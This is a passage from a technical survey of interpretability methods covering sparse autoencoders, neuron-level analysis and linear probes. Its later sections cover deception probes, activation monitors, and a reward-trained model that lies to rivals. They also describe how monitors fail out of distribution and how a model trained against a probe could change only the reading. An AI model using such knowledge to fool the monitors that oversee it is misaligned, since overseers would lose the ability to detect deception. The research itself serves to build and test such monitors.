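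The condition is the relaxed restricted isometry property (RIP) mentioned earlier, which covers only the atoms that are active in either of two inputs drawn from the data. For each such set, the matrix of cosines between the atoms should have all its eigenvalues within δ of 1. Checking every pair of inputs would take too long, so Nelson and colleagues take one input at a time and use the 80 atoms that the encoder ranks highest, twice the 40 it can activate. They compute the average squared distance of the eigenvalues from 1. This equals the sum of an atom's squared cosines with the other 79, averaged over the 80 atoms. It is zero if all the atoms are at right angles to one another.

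The expected value for random directions in 768 dimensions is 79/768, or 0.103. A standard SAE on Pythia-160M has a value of 0.183, so the atoms it tends to use together are more alike than random directions, but not by much.

An average can hide bad extremes, though, and the theorem is about the extremes. Random matrix theory predicts that for 80 random directions in 768 dimensions the eigenvalues run from about 0.46 to 1.75. That makes δ about 0.75 even for random atoms, which is too large for the classical L1 theorem. The theorem of Nelson and colleagues tolerates a larger δ. It establishes that two SAEs will have nearly the same atoms and codes if the condition holds, the data is varied enough and the reconstruction error is small, with the differences shrinking to zero as the error does. (While formalising the proof in the proof checker Lean, they found that the original assumption about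 variety was too weak, and replaced it.)

The 99.7% agreement reported earlier for SAEs with a five-step encoder came from synthetic data with fully random atoms. Agreement was still 87% on a harder version of the data, in which the true atoms were clustered. The results on Pythia-160M were much worse.

| SAE | Reconstruction error | Isometry measure | Agreement on active atoms | Agreement with a classical solver |
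|---|---|---|---|---|
| TopK | 0.166 | 0.183 | 40% | 35% |
| TopK with signed coefficients | 0.177 | 0.183 | 63% | 40% |
| The same, with a penalty on the isometry measure | 0.179 | 0.114 | 53% | 47% |
| The same, with a five-step encoder | 0.148 | 0.132 | 38% | 34% |

Agreement of 40% means that two SAEs with 40 active atoms each share about 23 of them. At 63%, they share about 31.

The five-step encoder nearly solved the problem on synthetic data. On Pythia, it had the lowest reconstruction error of the four SAEs but also the lowest agreement between training runs, so ranking them by reconstruction alone would put the least stable one first. Nelson and colleagues conclude that the main obstacle is now optimisation rather than the encoder's function class, because the training runs reach different solutions.

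The isometry measure also predicts agreement poorly. The first two SAEs have the same value, 0.183, but very different agreement. Adding the penalty brought the value close to that of random atoms, but agreement fell from 63% to 53%. When a classical sparse-coding algorithm replaced the encoder, the penalty raised agreement from 40% to 47%. So better-conditioned atoms seem to make the codes easier to determine, as the theory predicts, but the SAE's own encoder does not benefit. The theorem also requires a small reconstruction error, and 0.15 to 0.18 is not small for inputs of length 1.

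Of the changes in the table, only allowing signed coefficients clearly improved stability on the language model. Wang and colleagues tried another change, training the SAE so that its atoms have a fixed order and the first few must reconstruct the input as well as they can without the rest. In a toy problem with 100 planted features, the average cosine between a true feature and its matched atom rose from 0.48 to 0.81. On Gemma-2-2B, roughly the first thousand of 4,096 atoms were more stable between runs than in a Matryoshka SAE, but average stability across all the atoms was lower. The method is probably still worthwhile for a researcher who only looks at the leading atoms.

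All the SAEs in these stability tests cap the number of active entries, so the results do not show how stable L1-trained SAEs are.

### The wrong number of active entries

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *Sparse but Wrong*, show that a wrong choice of L0, the number of active entries, can corrupt the whole dictionary. Researchers usually treat this choice as a matter of preference, since fewer active entries give simpler codes and more give better reconstructions.

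Chanin and Garriga-Alonso's smallest example has five features at right angles to each other, each active 40% of the time, so two are active on average. One feature tends to occur with each of the other four. A BatchTopK SAE limited to an average of two active entries learned all five features correctly. When they lowered the limit to 1.8 and started training from the correct dictionary, the SAE moved away from it. The atoms for the other four features each gained a component of the first feature, which let them partly reconstruct it when the limit left no entry for it. When the correlation was negative, the added component was negative too.

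In an example with 50 features, an average of 11 were active at once. With a limit of 5 active latents (an L0 of 5), the trained SAE had a squared error of 2.73, while an SAE given the true features had an error of 4.88. The objective therefore favored incorrect features. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso prove that when L0 is too low, the correct dictionary is not a local minimum of the expected error, so more data or compute would not help.

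The features in these examples are exactly orthogonal, so the dictionary satisfies every geometric condition in the recovery theorems, including coherence and RIP, and the data is a sparse sum of features, as the theory requires. Recovery fails only because the sparsity limit forces a sparser code than the true one. Even weak correlations cause this mixing, unlike the absorption described earlier, in which one feature occurs only with another. Most concepts in language are correlated with many others, so a low limit can affect nearly every atom.

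Setting L0 too high also mixed features, but many atoms stayed correct. An SAE that started training at 20 active entries and came down to 11 ended with the right features, while one that started at 2 and went up did not fully recover. When the right L0 is uncertain, it is therefore better to set it too high than too low.

Nobody knows the right L0 for a real model. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso propose measuring the average absolute cosine between pairs of atoms, since atoms that have absorbed pieces of the same features become more alike. In the toy problems, this average was lowest at the true L0. On Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.2-1B, it rose sharply below an L0 of about 200, and sparse probing worked best at around the same point. The curves are sometimes flat over a wide range, so the measure is better at ruling out values that are far too low than at finding the best one. Many published SAEs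 have an L0 below 100, which is too low by this measure.

JumpReLU SAEs performed better than BatchTopK SAEs at high L0 settings. In the toy problem, their L0 tended to stay near the true value over a wide range of sparsity penalties. This may be because each JumpReLU atom has its own threshold, while BatchTopK applies one cutoff to all atoms.

A bad L0 probably doesn't explain why the partly random SAEs did so well. Korznikov and colleagues used exactly the right L0 in their synthetic test. On Gemma-2-2B, they used between 80 and 320 active entries, on the same layer where Chanin and Garriga-Alonso found the best values to be near 200.

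### Results in use

A dictionary could be useful even if it is unstable and incomplete, but the evidence on usefulness is mostly disappointing. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso cite two 2025 studies in which SAEs did worse than supervised baselines, one on steering a model's behaviour and one on sparse probing. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team also reported negative results on downstream tasks and lowered the priority of SAE research.

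A poorly chosen L0 may explain part of the poor record on steering. If an atom is a mixture of correlated features, steering a model along it activates all of them together, even in combinations that never occur in text. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggested this explanation but did not test it.

More stable SAEs do not seem to work better. Nelson and colleagues ran their four SAEs from Pythia-160M through a standard set of benchmarks, and sparse probing accuracy was between 0.906 and 0.909 for all of them. The SAE with the highest agreement between runs scored lowest on probing and on a test of whether removing an atom affects only the intended concept. Plain TopK was best at removing spurious correlations, scoring 0.38 against 0.29 to 0.35 for the others. The differences are mostly small, and four SAEs on one small model are limited evidence.

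By December 2026, the interpretability team at Anthropic had also moved away from its long-term aim of decomposing a model into interpretable components, and towards work that can help safety within about 18 months, such as detecting misaligned reasoning that doesn't appear in a model's written output (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The stated reasons are mainly urgent safety needs, so the change is not a judgment of whether SAEs work.

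SAEs can be defended without claiming that they recover a model's features. A researcher can use a dictionary to get ideas about what a model is doing and then test each idea by intervening on the model. If the intervention works, it hardly matters that another training run would have suggested a different idea. Nelson and colleagues object that if two SAEs imply two different mechanisms, both cannot be correct. That seems too strong when the dictionaries divide the same content differently, with "red" and "triangle" in one and "red triangle" in the other. Korznikov and colleagues consider a related defence, that groups of atoms carry meaning even if single atoms don't. They answer that researchers label and steer single atoms in practice, and that the best restricted SAE is still only 3 to 8% behind when probing uses five atoms.

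SAEs therefore remain defensible for exploration, as long as researchers rely on the follow-up test and give little weight to a plausible label. This does not justify concluding that a model lacks a feature because the SAE did not find it. If SAEs tend to miss rare features, an auditor who searches a dictionary for a deception feature and finds none has learned little about whether the model has one.

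### Back to individual neurons

SAEs became popular because individual neurons looked uninterpretable. A single neuron might respond to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network represents more features than it has neurons or dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. If that is right, researchers have to disentangle the features before they can study them, and SAEs are one way to do this. In late 2026, several groups argued that individual neurons had been interpretable all along.

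In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, an essay presented as a working hypothesis, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the classic evidence that neurons mix unrelated features. Cammarata helped find the best-known example, an image-model circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons, but now thinks that no later part of the network recovers the car feature from them. In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of neurons had one main job and about 7% had two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. Many apparent mixtures were a neuron's original job extended by small steps. For example, one neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself". Cammarata admits that the percentages depend on how many weak activations are counted and on what qualifies as one job.

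*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, a companion paper by Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), offers firmer measurements. Switching off the weakest 92% of neuron activations in the specialised sub-networks of another Qwen model raised the model's loss by only 2.9%. Written descriptions of neurons predicted with 95% accuracy whether a neuron would fire on a passage, but this is not strong evidence by itself, because partly random SAEs scored 0.87 on a similar test. In a harder and more convincing test, activations simulated from the descriptions undid 73% of the recoverable damage from removing a neuron. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues also accept that some neurons really do have unrelated jobs.

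*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, Anthropic, 2026) examines what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in Llama-3.1-8B fires for both a password-cracking program and the author of a Gospel, and in both cases it adds "John" to the output. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases. Facts depended on many neurons together, but those neurons generally represented related concepts.

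These findings weaken one of the main reasons for training SAEs, the argument that neurons are too entangled to interpret individually. They do not rule out superposition in the residual stream, the vector that each layer reads from and adds to. Most of the SAEs in this section work on that stream. Each layer of Llama-3.1-8B has 14,336 neurons writing into a stream with 4,096 dimensions, so the stream would have to carry more directions than it has dimensions even if every neuron represented exactly one feature.

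If the model's own neurons served as the dictionary, nobody would need to learn one. A neuron always adds a multiple of the same fixed vector to the residual stream, so the atoms are in the model's weights and the coefficients are its activations. Recovery, stability and the choice of L0 would stop being problems, at least for the part of the stream that neurons write, since attention layers write to it too. The remaining assumption is that few neurons matter at a time, and the evidence for this is mixed. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 open models need on each token to keep the rise in loss to 2.9%. Within the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 22% in the largest, but the number rose about twentyfold, and the number determines how much a person has to examine to explain a single prediction.

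How useful the neurons are in practice is a separate question. Shone and Dunlap (2026) found in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods and helped an auditor find behaviours hidden by fine-tuning. The neurons also detected harmful text better than a keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples.

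## Does a linear probe find what the network uses?

A linear probe avoids one of the main difficulties with sparse autoencoders (SAEs), because the researcher chooses a property in advance and only has to fit a linear classifier to labelled examples. This fitting problem is convex, so training finds the best linear classifier for the training data. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, fitted probes throughout several image networks. In ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, the probe's error fell from 99% on the raw image to 31% at the last layer they tested.

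That guarantee holds even if the network has learned nothing. In a small digit-recognition network with random, untrained weights, passing the image through the layers cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. With 4,000 examples and 4,096-dimensional activations, some linear probe will almost always classify every example correctly, even if the labels are random. Researchers therefore measure accuracy on held-out examples, but high accuracy on those doesn't show that the network uses the property.

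### The linear representation hypothesis

When researchers draw conclusions about a network from a probe's accuracy, they usually rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the idea that networks represent features as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby et al., 2026) counted 447 new papers that used the phrase in 2025, up from 11 in 2023, and found that its meaning varied between papers.

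The strong version of the linear representation hypothesis, that networks represent all their features as single directions, is false. For example, language models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak version, that networks represent only some features as single directions, is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is not one of those features.

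The answer can also depend on how a researcher defines the property. In a model trained on the board game Othello, linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white piece reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, while probes for "my piece" or "your piece" reached 99%. A researcher who tested only for black and white would have wrongly concluded that the model had no linear representation of the board.

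Lee and colleagues propose that every claim should name the model, layer, property and data, and say whether it concerns formation or use. Formation means that the property becomes linearly decodable from the activations, and use means that later layers rely on it to produce the output. A probe tests only formation. One well-known theory connects the two by showing that, under a suitable way of measuring angles, the same direction serves both to read a concept and to change it. However, the proof covers only the last layer, and probes tend to work best in the middle layers.

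### Storing a feature and reading it out

The claim that a network encodes features linearly combines two ideas, which Garg and colleagues call linear representation and linear access. Under linear representation, an activation vector is a sum of feature directions a₁, a₂, … weighted by the features' strengths z₁, z₂, …. Linear access also requires a probe vector bᵢ for each feature, whose dot product with the activation vector is close to zᵢ.

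The two can come apart because of interference. The reading of feature i is

zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + the sum of zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ) over the other active features j.

Ideally bᵢ·aᵢ is 1 and all the other products are zero, but that is impossible when there are more features than dimensions. If k features are active at strengths of up to 1 and the reading may be off by at most ε, it is enough to keep every unwanted product below ε/k. Random directions achieve this with on the order of k² log m dimensions, where m is the total number of features. Nonlinear decoding by compressed sensing, described earlier, needs only about k log(m/k). Doubling the number of active features therefore roughly doubles the dimensions needed for nonlinear decoding but quadruples them for linear decoding.

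Garg and colleagues also prove that a better arrangement of the features could reduce the required dimension very little. If the dimension is much below k², any sufficiently large group of features contains a pair that interferes by more than ε/k. It follows by counting that some feature has at least 2k interfering partners. At least k of these shift its reading in the same direction, so an input that activates those k gives an error above ε. Adding a threshold does not help, nor does using the probe only to detect whether a feature is present.

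This is a worst-case result, and typical inputs are much easier. With 131,072 random directions in 4,096 dimensions and 40 active features of strength 1, the usual error on an absent feature is about 0.1 by a rough calculation, because most of the interference cancels. The worst choice of 40 features would raise the error to about 2.3, well above the reading for a feature that is present. Related concepts often occur together and may have similar directions, so real inputs probably cause larger errors than random ones. A failed linear probe is therefore weak evidence that a network lacks a feature.

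Even a successful probe vector can differ from the direction that represents the feature. Suppose "cat" has direction (1, 0) and "happy" has direction (0.6, 0.8). The cat probe has to be at right angles to "happy" to ignore it, and the vector (1, −0.75) reads exactly 1 for "cat" and 0 for "happy". But adding that vector to an activation adds 1.56 units of "cat" and removes 0.94 units of "happy". In high dimensions, a feature's probe vector and its direction can be almost at right angles, although they have to align if both have lengths close to 1. An intervention along a probe vector can therefore fail, or have side effects, even when the network uses the feature.

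### Control tasks and amnesic probing

Researchers questioned what probe accuracy meant well before they applied probes to safety. One concern was that the probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, tested this on ELMo, an early language model. They gave each word a random tag, the same everywhere it appeared, and trained probes to predict it. Since the tags mean nothing, a probe can only succeed by memorising them. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on this control task.

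For parts of speech, a linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference (its selectivity) of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5. The more flexible probe gained 0.1 points of accuracy but had far more capacity to memorise. Control tasks can also change the comparison between layers. Probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than probes on its second, but less selective (26.0 against 31.4).

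*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task is too unlike language. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb, but in the control it always has the same tag, so the best possible model memorises the tags. This seems a fair objection to using selectivity to measure how well a layer represents grammar. Comparing a probe with its control is still useful for catching one that could have reached its score by memorising.

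Control tasks do not test whether the network uses a property, so in *Amnesic Probing* (2020), Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues removed the property and measured how the model's behaviour changed. They trained a linear classifier for the property on the activations of BERT, a language model that predicts missing words, and then deleted the directions the classifier relied on. They repeated this until no linear classifier could beat guessing the most common label. As a control, they deleted the same number of random directions. Before any deletion, BERT predicted about 94% of words correctly.

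| Property | Probe accuracy | Directions deleted | Word accuracy afterwards | Word accuracy after random deletion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical dependency | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech (fine) | 89.5% | 585 | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech (coarse) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 93.5% | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
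| End of phrase | 83.1% | 22 | 94.3% | 93.9% |

Parts of speech clearly matter to BERT's predictions. Phrase boundaries are easy to decode from its activations (always guessing the more common answer would score only about 59%), but deleting the information about them did not harm the predictions. The result for grammatical dependency is less informative because removing that information meant deleting 738 of the activations' 768 dimensions, and deleting any 738 would ruin most predictions.

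Elazar and colleagues found almost no correlation between probe accuracy and importance, but they tested only six properties, too few to rule one out. The results also depended on whether BERT could see the word it had to predict, as it could in the table. When they hid the word, as in BERT's training, deleting the end-of-phrase information lowered accuracy by 1.5 points, while deleting random directions lowered it by 0.4.

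A probe can also miss activations that affect the output. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a model that counts the objects in a picture, which it processes as a grid of patches. In the middle layers, they copied one object's activation from a picture with two objects into a picture with one, at a place where that object was already present. The model's answer changed from 1 to 2, even though probes could barely read the count from such patches. In the final layers, probes read the count with more than 90% accuracy, but copying the activations did not change the answer. A plausible explanation is that the model has already gathered the count elsewhere by then, so the information left in the patches no longer affects the answer.

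Decodability and use can also diverge during training. Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026), in *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, followed 12 linguistic properties through the training of two small language models. They measured selectivity and how sensitive the model's loss was to changes along the probe's directions. Selectivity mostly rose and stayed high, but for several properties the sensitivity peaked early and then declined. For those properties, probe accuracy later in training is weak evidence of how much the loss still depends on the probe's directions.

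### Why least squares favours unused directions

Part of the problem can come from how researchers fit the probe. Emneby, Yocum and Allen (2026), in *Pretty Linear Liars*, analyse probes that predict a number, such as a year, by least squares. They describe the activations by their principal directions, which are at right angles to each other and along which the activations vary independently in the linear sense, with zero correlation. The fitting problem then splits into a separate problem for each direction, and the best weight is

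w = covariance with the target / (variance + λ/n).

Here n is the number of examples and λ is the strength of a ridge penalty, which adds λ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Ordinary least squares has λ = 0, so the weight is the covariance divided by the variance.

A direction unrelated to the target will still have a nonzero covariance with it in a finite sample of size n. If the direction has standard deviation σ and the target has standard deviation 1, this chance covariance is typically about σ/√n. Dividing by the variance σ² gives a weight of about 1/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

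Suppose there are 10,000 examples. A direction that the network uses has a standard deviation of 2 and a covariance of 1 with the target, so its weight is 1/4 = 0.25. An unused direction has a standard deviation of 0.01 and a chance covariance of 0.0001. Its variance is also 0.0001, so its weight is 1, and the probe points mainly along this unused direction. The probe loss doesn't reveal the problem, because the activations vary so little along the unused direction that it hardly affects the predictions. With a ridge penalty of λ/n = 0.01, the weights become 0.249 and 0.0099, and the probe points almost entirely along the direction the network uses.

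Such covariances can also come from sources other than sampling noise. A low-variance direction may have a real correlation with the target that the network never uses, and least squares magnifies that too, however much data there is. The derivation shows that least squares is prone to this error and that ridge reduces it. It does not show that ridge finds the directions a network uses, and a network could in principle use low-variance ones.

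### Testing probes by intervention

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first is a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The best possible predictor tracks the probability of each state, so the researchers know exactly what the correct output is after any change to those probabilities. The second is the language model Llama-2-7B, which they gave 8,000 prompts of the form "[name] was born in 19". The probe predicts the person's birth year from the activations at the end of the name. To test a direction, the researchers replaced one person's coordinate along it with another person's and checked whether the model's predicted decade changed to the second person's.

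One study compared an unregularised probe, a ridge probe and a direction trained directly to make the interventions work in each network. The ridge probe used the penalty that gave the lowest intervention loss.

| Network | Direction | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along it | Angle to the intervention-trained direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toy transformer | Unregularised | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 90° |
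| | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 29° |
| | Intervention-trained | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | – |
| Llama-2-7B | Unregularised | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 85° |
| | Ridge | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26° |
| | Intervention-trained | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.3 | – |

On Llama, the unregularised probe had the lowest probe loss, but intervening along it left the error at 13.7, the same as with no intervention. Intervening along the ridge probe roughly halved the error. These errors are in squared decades, so even the intervention-trained direction missed by about 2.5 decades. The ridge probe largely ignored Llama's highest-variance principal direction (variance 25,570), so it was not just picking out the directions with the most variance.

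The researchers fitted and scored these probes on the same data, which makes the unregularised probe on Llama look much better than it is. A probe with 4,096 weights, fitted to 8,000 examples, can fit about half of any random noise in the target. In a separate check, they fitted the probes on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The unregularised probe's loss rose from 0.05 to 0.38, while the ridge probe's rose only from 0.27 to 0.28. Textbook least-squares formulas reproduce all three unregularised losses almost exactly if the part of the target that no linear readout can predict has a variance of 0.14. The low probe loss on Llama was therefore due to overfitting, which a routine held-out test would have shown.

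The toy transformer is a better demonstration because a held-out test did not reveal the problem there. The main experiment used every possible sequence of up to eight symbols, so it had no sampling noise. In a separate held-out check, the unregularised probe still predicted about ten times better than the ridge probe (0.0004 against 0.005), yet steering with it had almost no effect on the output. One principal direction, with a variance of about 10⁻¹⁸, accounted for 92% of the unregularised probe's squared weight. Variation that small is in the range of rounding error, so the direction may not be a meaningful part of the network's computation.

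The interventions along the unregularised directions were also very small. On Llama, the swapped coordinate has a standard deviation of 0.14, against 2.0 for the ridge direction. The test therefore shows that changes along the unregularised direction have no effect at the sizes that occur naturally, which are the sizes that matter for what the network uses. Emneby and colleagues also searched for an effective combination of the 100 principal directions with the most weight in the unregularised Llama probe. They found none, though these directions held only 35% of the probe's squared weight.

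The experiments cover one language model and one property, and the theory applies to numerical targets, whereas most probes in practice are logistic classifiers. Logistic probes have at least a related problem. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) fitted logistic truth probes with different amounts of regularisation. Training accuracy alone could not determine which features the probe "relied on", because it stayed between 98% and 100% while the 30 SAE features with the most weight changed almost completely. The lists for the unregularised and most regularised probes had an overlap of 7% (shared features divided by all features on either list).

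### Truth probes and behaviour

For their main test, Tiwari and colleagues used a different truth probe with no regularisation setting. They instructed the language model Gemma-2-9B to answer "True" or "False" deceptively, and used an SAE to split its activations into 16,384 features. They ranked the features by how closely they aligned with the probe, and again by how sensitive the model's answer was to them. The top 16 features in each ranking had only 2 in common. They then removed different sets of features and counted how many answers changed.

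| What they removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The whole truth direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment and strength of activation | 17.6% |
| 16 features near the top of both rankings | 12.1% |
| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| The 16 features the answer was most sensitive to | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

The title overstates the result. Removing the whole truth direction had the largest effect in the table, so the model uses something along it. The probe's weights alone failed to identify the important features, because a feature can align closely with the probe but rarely be active. Taking activation into account when choosing features nearly tripled the effect of removing them. The random control is also weak, since most SAE features are zero on any given input and removing them changes nothing. On held-out statements, with slightly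 larger sets of features, the gap narrowed, with an effect of 12.2% for features in both rankings and 8.5% for features aligned only with the probe.

Removing the features also did not make the model honest. In a run with 800 statements, 90 answers changed, 86 of them from "True" to "False", and accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features seem to push the model towards answering "True", whether or not that is correct.

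Other experiments found a larger gap between what a probe can detect and what affects the model's answers. *Knowing, and Saying It Only When Asked* (2026) examines 25 prompts on which the language model Minerva-7B gave a false answer. A probe could tell true premises from false ones with 77% accuracy, but removing its direction restored the correct answer in none of the 25 cases. Removing a direction tied to the false answer itself restored it in 11. In *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026), truth was perfectly decodable, but steering along the fitted direction also had no effect. However, the model gave no truthful answers in that condition before steering, so the test could only have detected an increase.

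A direction may also have the opposite effect on behaviour from the one its label suggests. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) tests whether a direction that marks repeated names was causing a model's below-chance performance. Removing the direction lowered accuracy from 32% to as low as 23%, while removing random directions changed little.

Sometimes a direction that decodes a feature also controls it. *Steering the Language Axis* (2026) reports that adding a language direction reliably switched the output language across several model families, though the best layer varied. The researchers found that direction by principal component analysis, which picks out directions of high variance and so avoids the error that least squares makes.

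### When prediction is enough

A probe that reliably predicts deception is useful as a monitor even if the model never uses the direction it reads. The unregularised probe on the toy transformer would be an excellent monitor of the hidden states, although it is useless for changing them. The unregularised probe on Llama would be poor for both purposes. It would be a poor monitor because it overfits, which a held-out test is enough to reveal.

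*How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* (Oldfield, Im and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence for the reply. Its monitors predicted whether a model had changed its answer because of a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. These monitors are more powerful than linear probes, since they add small trainable adjustments to the model's own weights and can read the whole conversation. Some used the activations that had produced the answer, while others used activations produced when the same model reread the conversation in a different format.

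Monitors with the original activations had an AUROC of 0.96 to 0.98 across four models, and those with the reformatted conversation had 0.95 to 0.97. AUROC is the chance that a monitor ranks a random positive case above a random negative one. So a monitor can predict behaviour well without access to the computation that caused it. The original activations helped more on cases where rewording the input changed the model's behaviour, which suggests that some information is hard to recover by rereading the transcript.

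The reply is weaker when a monitor watches one feature and the model can reach the same output in other ways. *From Correlation to Cause* (2026) describes a feature that signals that a model is about to name "Mary". The feature still worked as a monitor when the researchers reworded the prompts, but using it to suppress the answer was much less robust. The monitor would, however, miss cases in which the model reaches "Mary" through other features. A test set that includes those cases would reveal the misses, so the problem calls for broader testing and does not require proof of causal use. Reliable prediction also requires later inputs to resemble the training data. If a probe puts a large weight on a direction that varied little in training, its predictions can fail when new inputs vary more along that direction.

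Whether the network uses the probe's direction matters again once developers act on the probe's reading. Deleting the direction won't remove a behaviour if the network doesn't use that direction to produce it. If developers train the model to keep the reading low, the model may learn to change only the reading. This could easily happen, since a tiny change to the toy transformer's activations moves the unregularised probe's reading all the way to a new value and leaves the output almost unchanged.

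## Does a probe still work on inputs unlike its training data?

A probe's accuracy on held-out examples predicts its accuracy on new inputs if both come from the same distribution. With 1,000 independent held-out examples, the measured error rate is within about 4.3 percentage points of the true rate at least 95% of the time, for any probe and any kind of data. There is no such guarantee for inputs from a different distribution, and safety monitors usually have to work on such inputs. For example, developers want to catch a model that deceives them on its own initiative, but they have few or no recorded cases, so they train probes on substitutes, such as a model following an instruction to lie about simple facts.

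### When two properties coincide in training

Suppose one coordinate of an activation is +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one. Another is +3 if the model is supposed to assert the statement and −3 if it is supposed to deny it. In the training data the model is always supposed to be truthful, so the two coordinates always have the same sign. A logistic probe with a ridge penalty gives them weights in the ratio 1 to 3, because the penalty favors small weights and the larger coordinate needs less weight to separate the classes. With weights of 1 and 3, true statements score 1 + 9 = 10 and false ones score −10, so the probe makes no errors on the training data.

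When the model is in a situation that calls for lying, a true statement has coordinates (1, −3) and scores 1 − 9 = −8, while a false one scores 8, so the probe is wrong every time. More training data of the same kind would not help, because no example in it distinguishes the two properties.

*The Truth Was Never Gone* reports this pattern in real language models. The system prompt states a secret bit, which the model should report correctly to an ally and incorrectly to a rival. The paper measures probes by AUC, another name for the previous section's AUROC. Guessing gives 0.5, and a value near 0 means that the probe ranks the negative example above the positive one in nearly every pair. One version of Gemma-2-9B had learned from rewards to lie to rivals every time. On its conversations with rivals, a truth probe fitted only on conversations with allies had an AUC of 0.006, while a probe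 fitted on both had an AUC of 1.000.

The second figure shows that the model still represented the truth, though the first could easily be mistaken for evidence that it had stopped. The comparison is not quite even, because the mixed probe had about twice as many examples. The probe may also be reading a copy of the input, since the prompt states the bit. A probe fitted on allies does not always reverse. On an instructed version of Llama-3.1-8B, two such probes were both perfect on held-out ally conversations, so ordinary validation could not have distinguished them, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

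### Deception probes

Researchers usually train a deception probe on factual statements, presenting each one with an instruction to be honest and again with an instruction to be deceptive. The probe, a linear classifier, learns to distinguish which instruction the model received. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (Natarajan, Jain and colleagues, 2026) tested such probes on ten datasets of more elaborate deception by Gemma-2-9B.

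| Choice of probe | Mean AUC | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| Default instructions | 0.689 | – |
| One probe for everything, chosen on a small validation sample | 0.721 | 0.032 |
| The best probe for each dataset, chosen afterwards | 0.797 | 0.108 |

The gain of 0.108 is an upper limit, because the probe was chosen using the test labels and the best of many noisy scores is biased upward. But some of the gain is real. When Natarajan and colleagues split each dataset in half, the probe that scored best on one half also scored best on the other 45% of the time, compared with 6% by chance. On synthetic data, a probe matched in advance to the type of deception beat the default in 12 of 16 cases. To get this benefit, an operator has to know which type of deception to expect.

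They also trained 2,000 probes with different settings. The wording of the instructions explained 70.6% of the variance in AUC, while the layer explained 2.7% and the set of training facts 2.5%. On Llama-3.3-70B, the instructions explained almost the same share, 71.0%. They conclude that these probes detect an intent to deceive, whatever the subject matter. This conclusion is stronger than the results support, because a setting's share of variance depends on how widely the experimenter varies it, and the Gemma sweep covered only three layers.

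The probes fail here mainly because of their training data, not because they are linear. Linear probes trained on part of a dataset and tested on the rest reached an AUC of at least 0.993 on nine of the ten datasets, so the information is in the activations. On one dataset, where models know a fact but face pressure to misstate it, the default probe scored 0.374. It flagged a truthful answer about the Boeing 737 MAX from a model told to protect Boeing's reputation, perhaps because honesty was out of character for that role.

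Training a probe on one kind of lie also doesn't prepare it to detect all the others. In *Beyond Liars' Bench*, Moustafa, Feser and Mai (2026) trained probes on fabrications, omissions, exaggerations or a mixture, then tested them on four datasets from Liars' Bench, a collection of lies that language models produced. The best training set changed with the dataset and the layer, and the mixture was never the best. Most of the probes scored between 0.12 and 0.19 on a dataset in which models deny knowing the answer to a hazardous question that they can answer. Moustafa and colleagues infer that a model represents this kind of lie in the opposite way to an ordinary fabrication.

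A more mundane possibility is that the probe treats denials of knowledge as honest, which would put its score far below chance. Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometry of Lies*, point out that 125 of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset are such denials. A rule that flags every "I don't know" gets an AUC of 0.916 without using any activations. They therefore compared 78 lies with 112 honest replies, all using the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They tested directions built from the model's role-play of honest and deceptive characters. On three of four models, the broadest of these directions had transferred better across the whole benchmark than probes trained on a single dataset. On Llama's identical replies, none of the role-play directions did better than random directions can.

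A direction built by contrasting answerable and unanswerable questions separated identical replies on two models, and narrowly on a third. But a detector with a good AUC can still perform poorly at the thresholds an operator would use. With the threshold set to flag 1% of honest answers, none of the six detectors that Al Zami and colleagues tested this way caught as many as half the lies on any model.

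### Looking for directions that transfer

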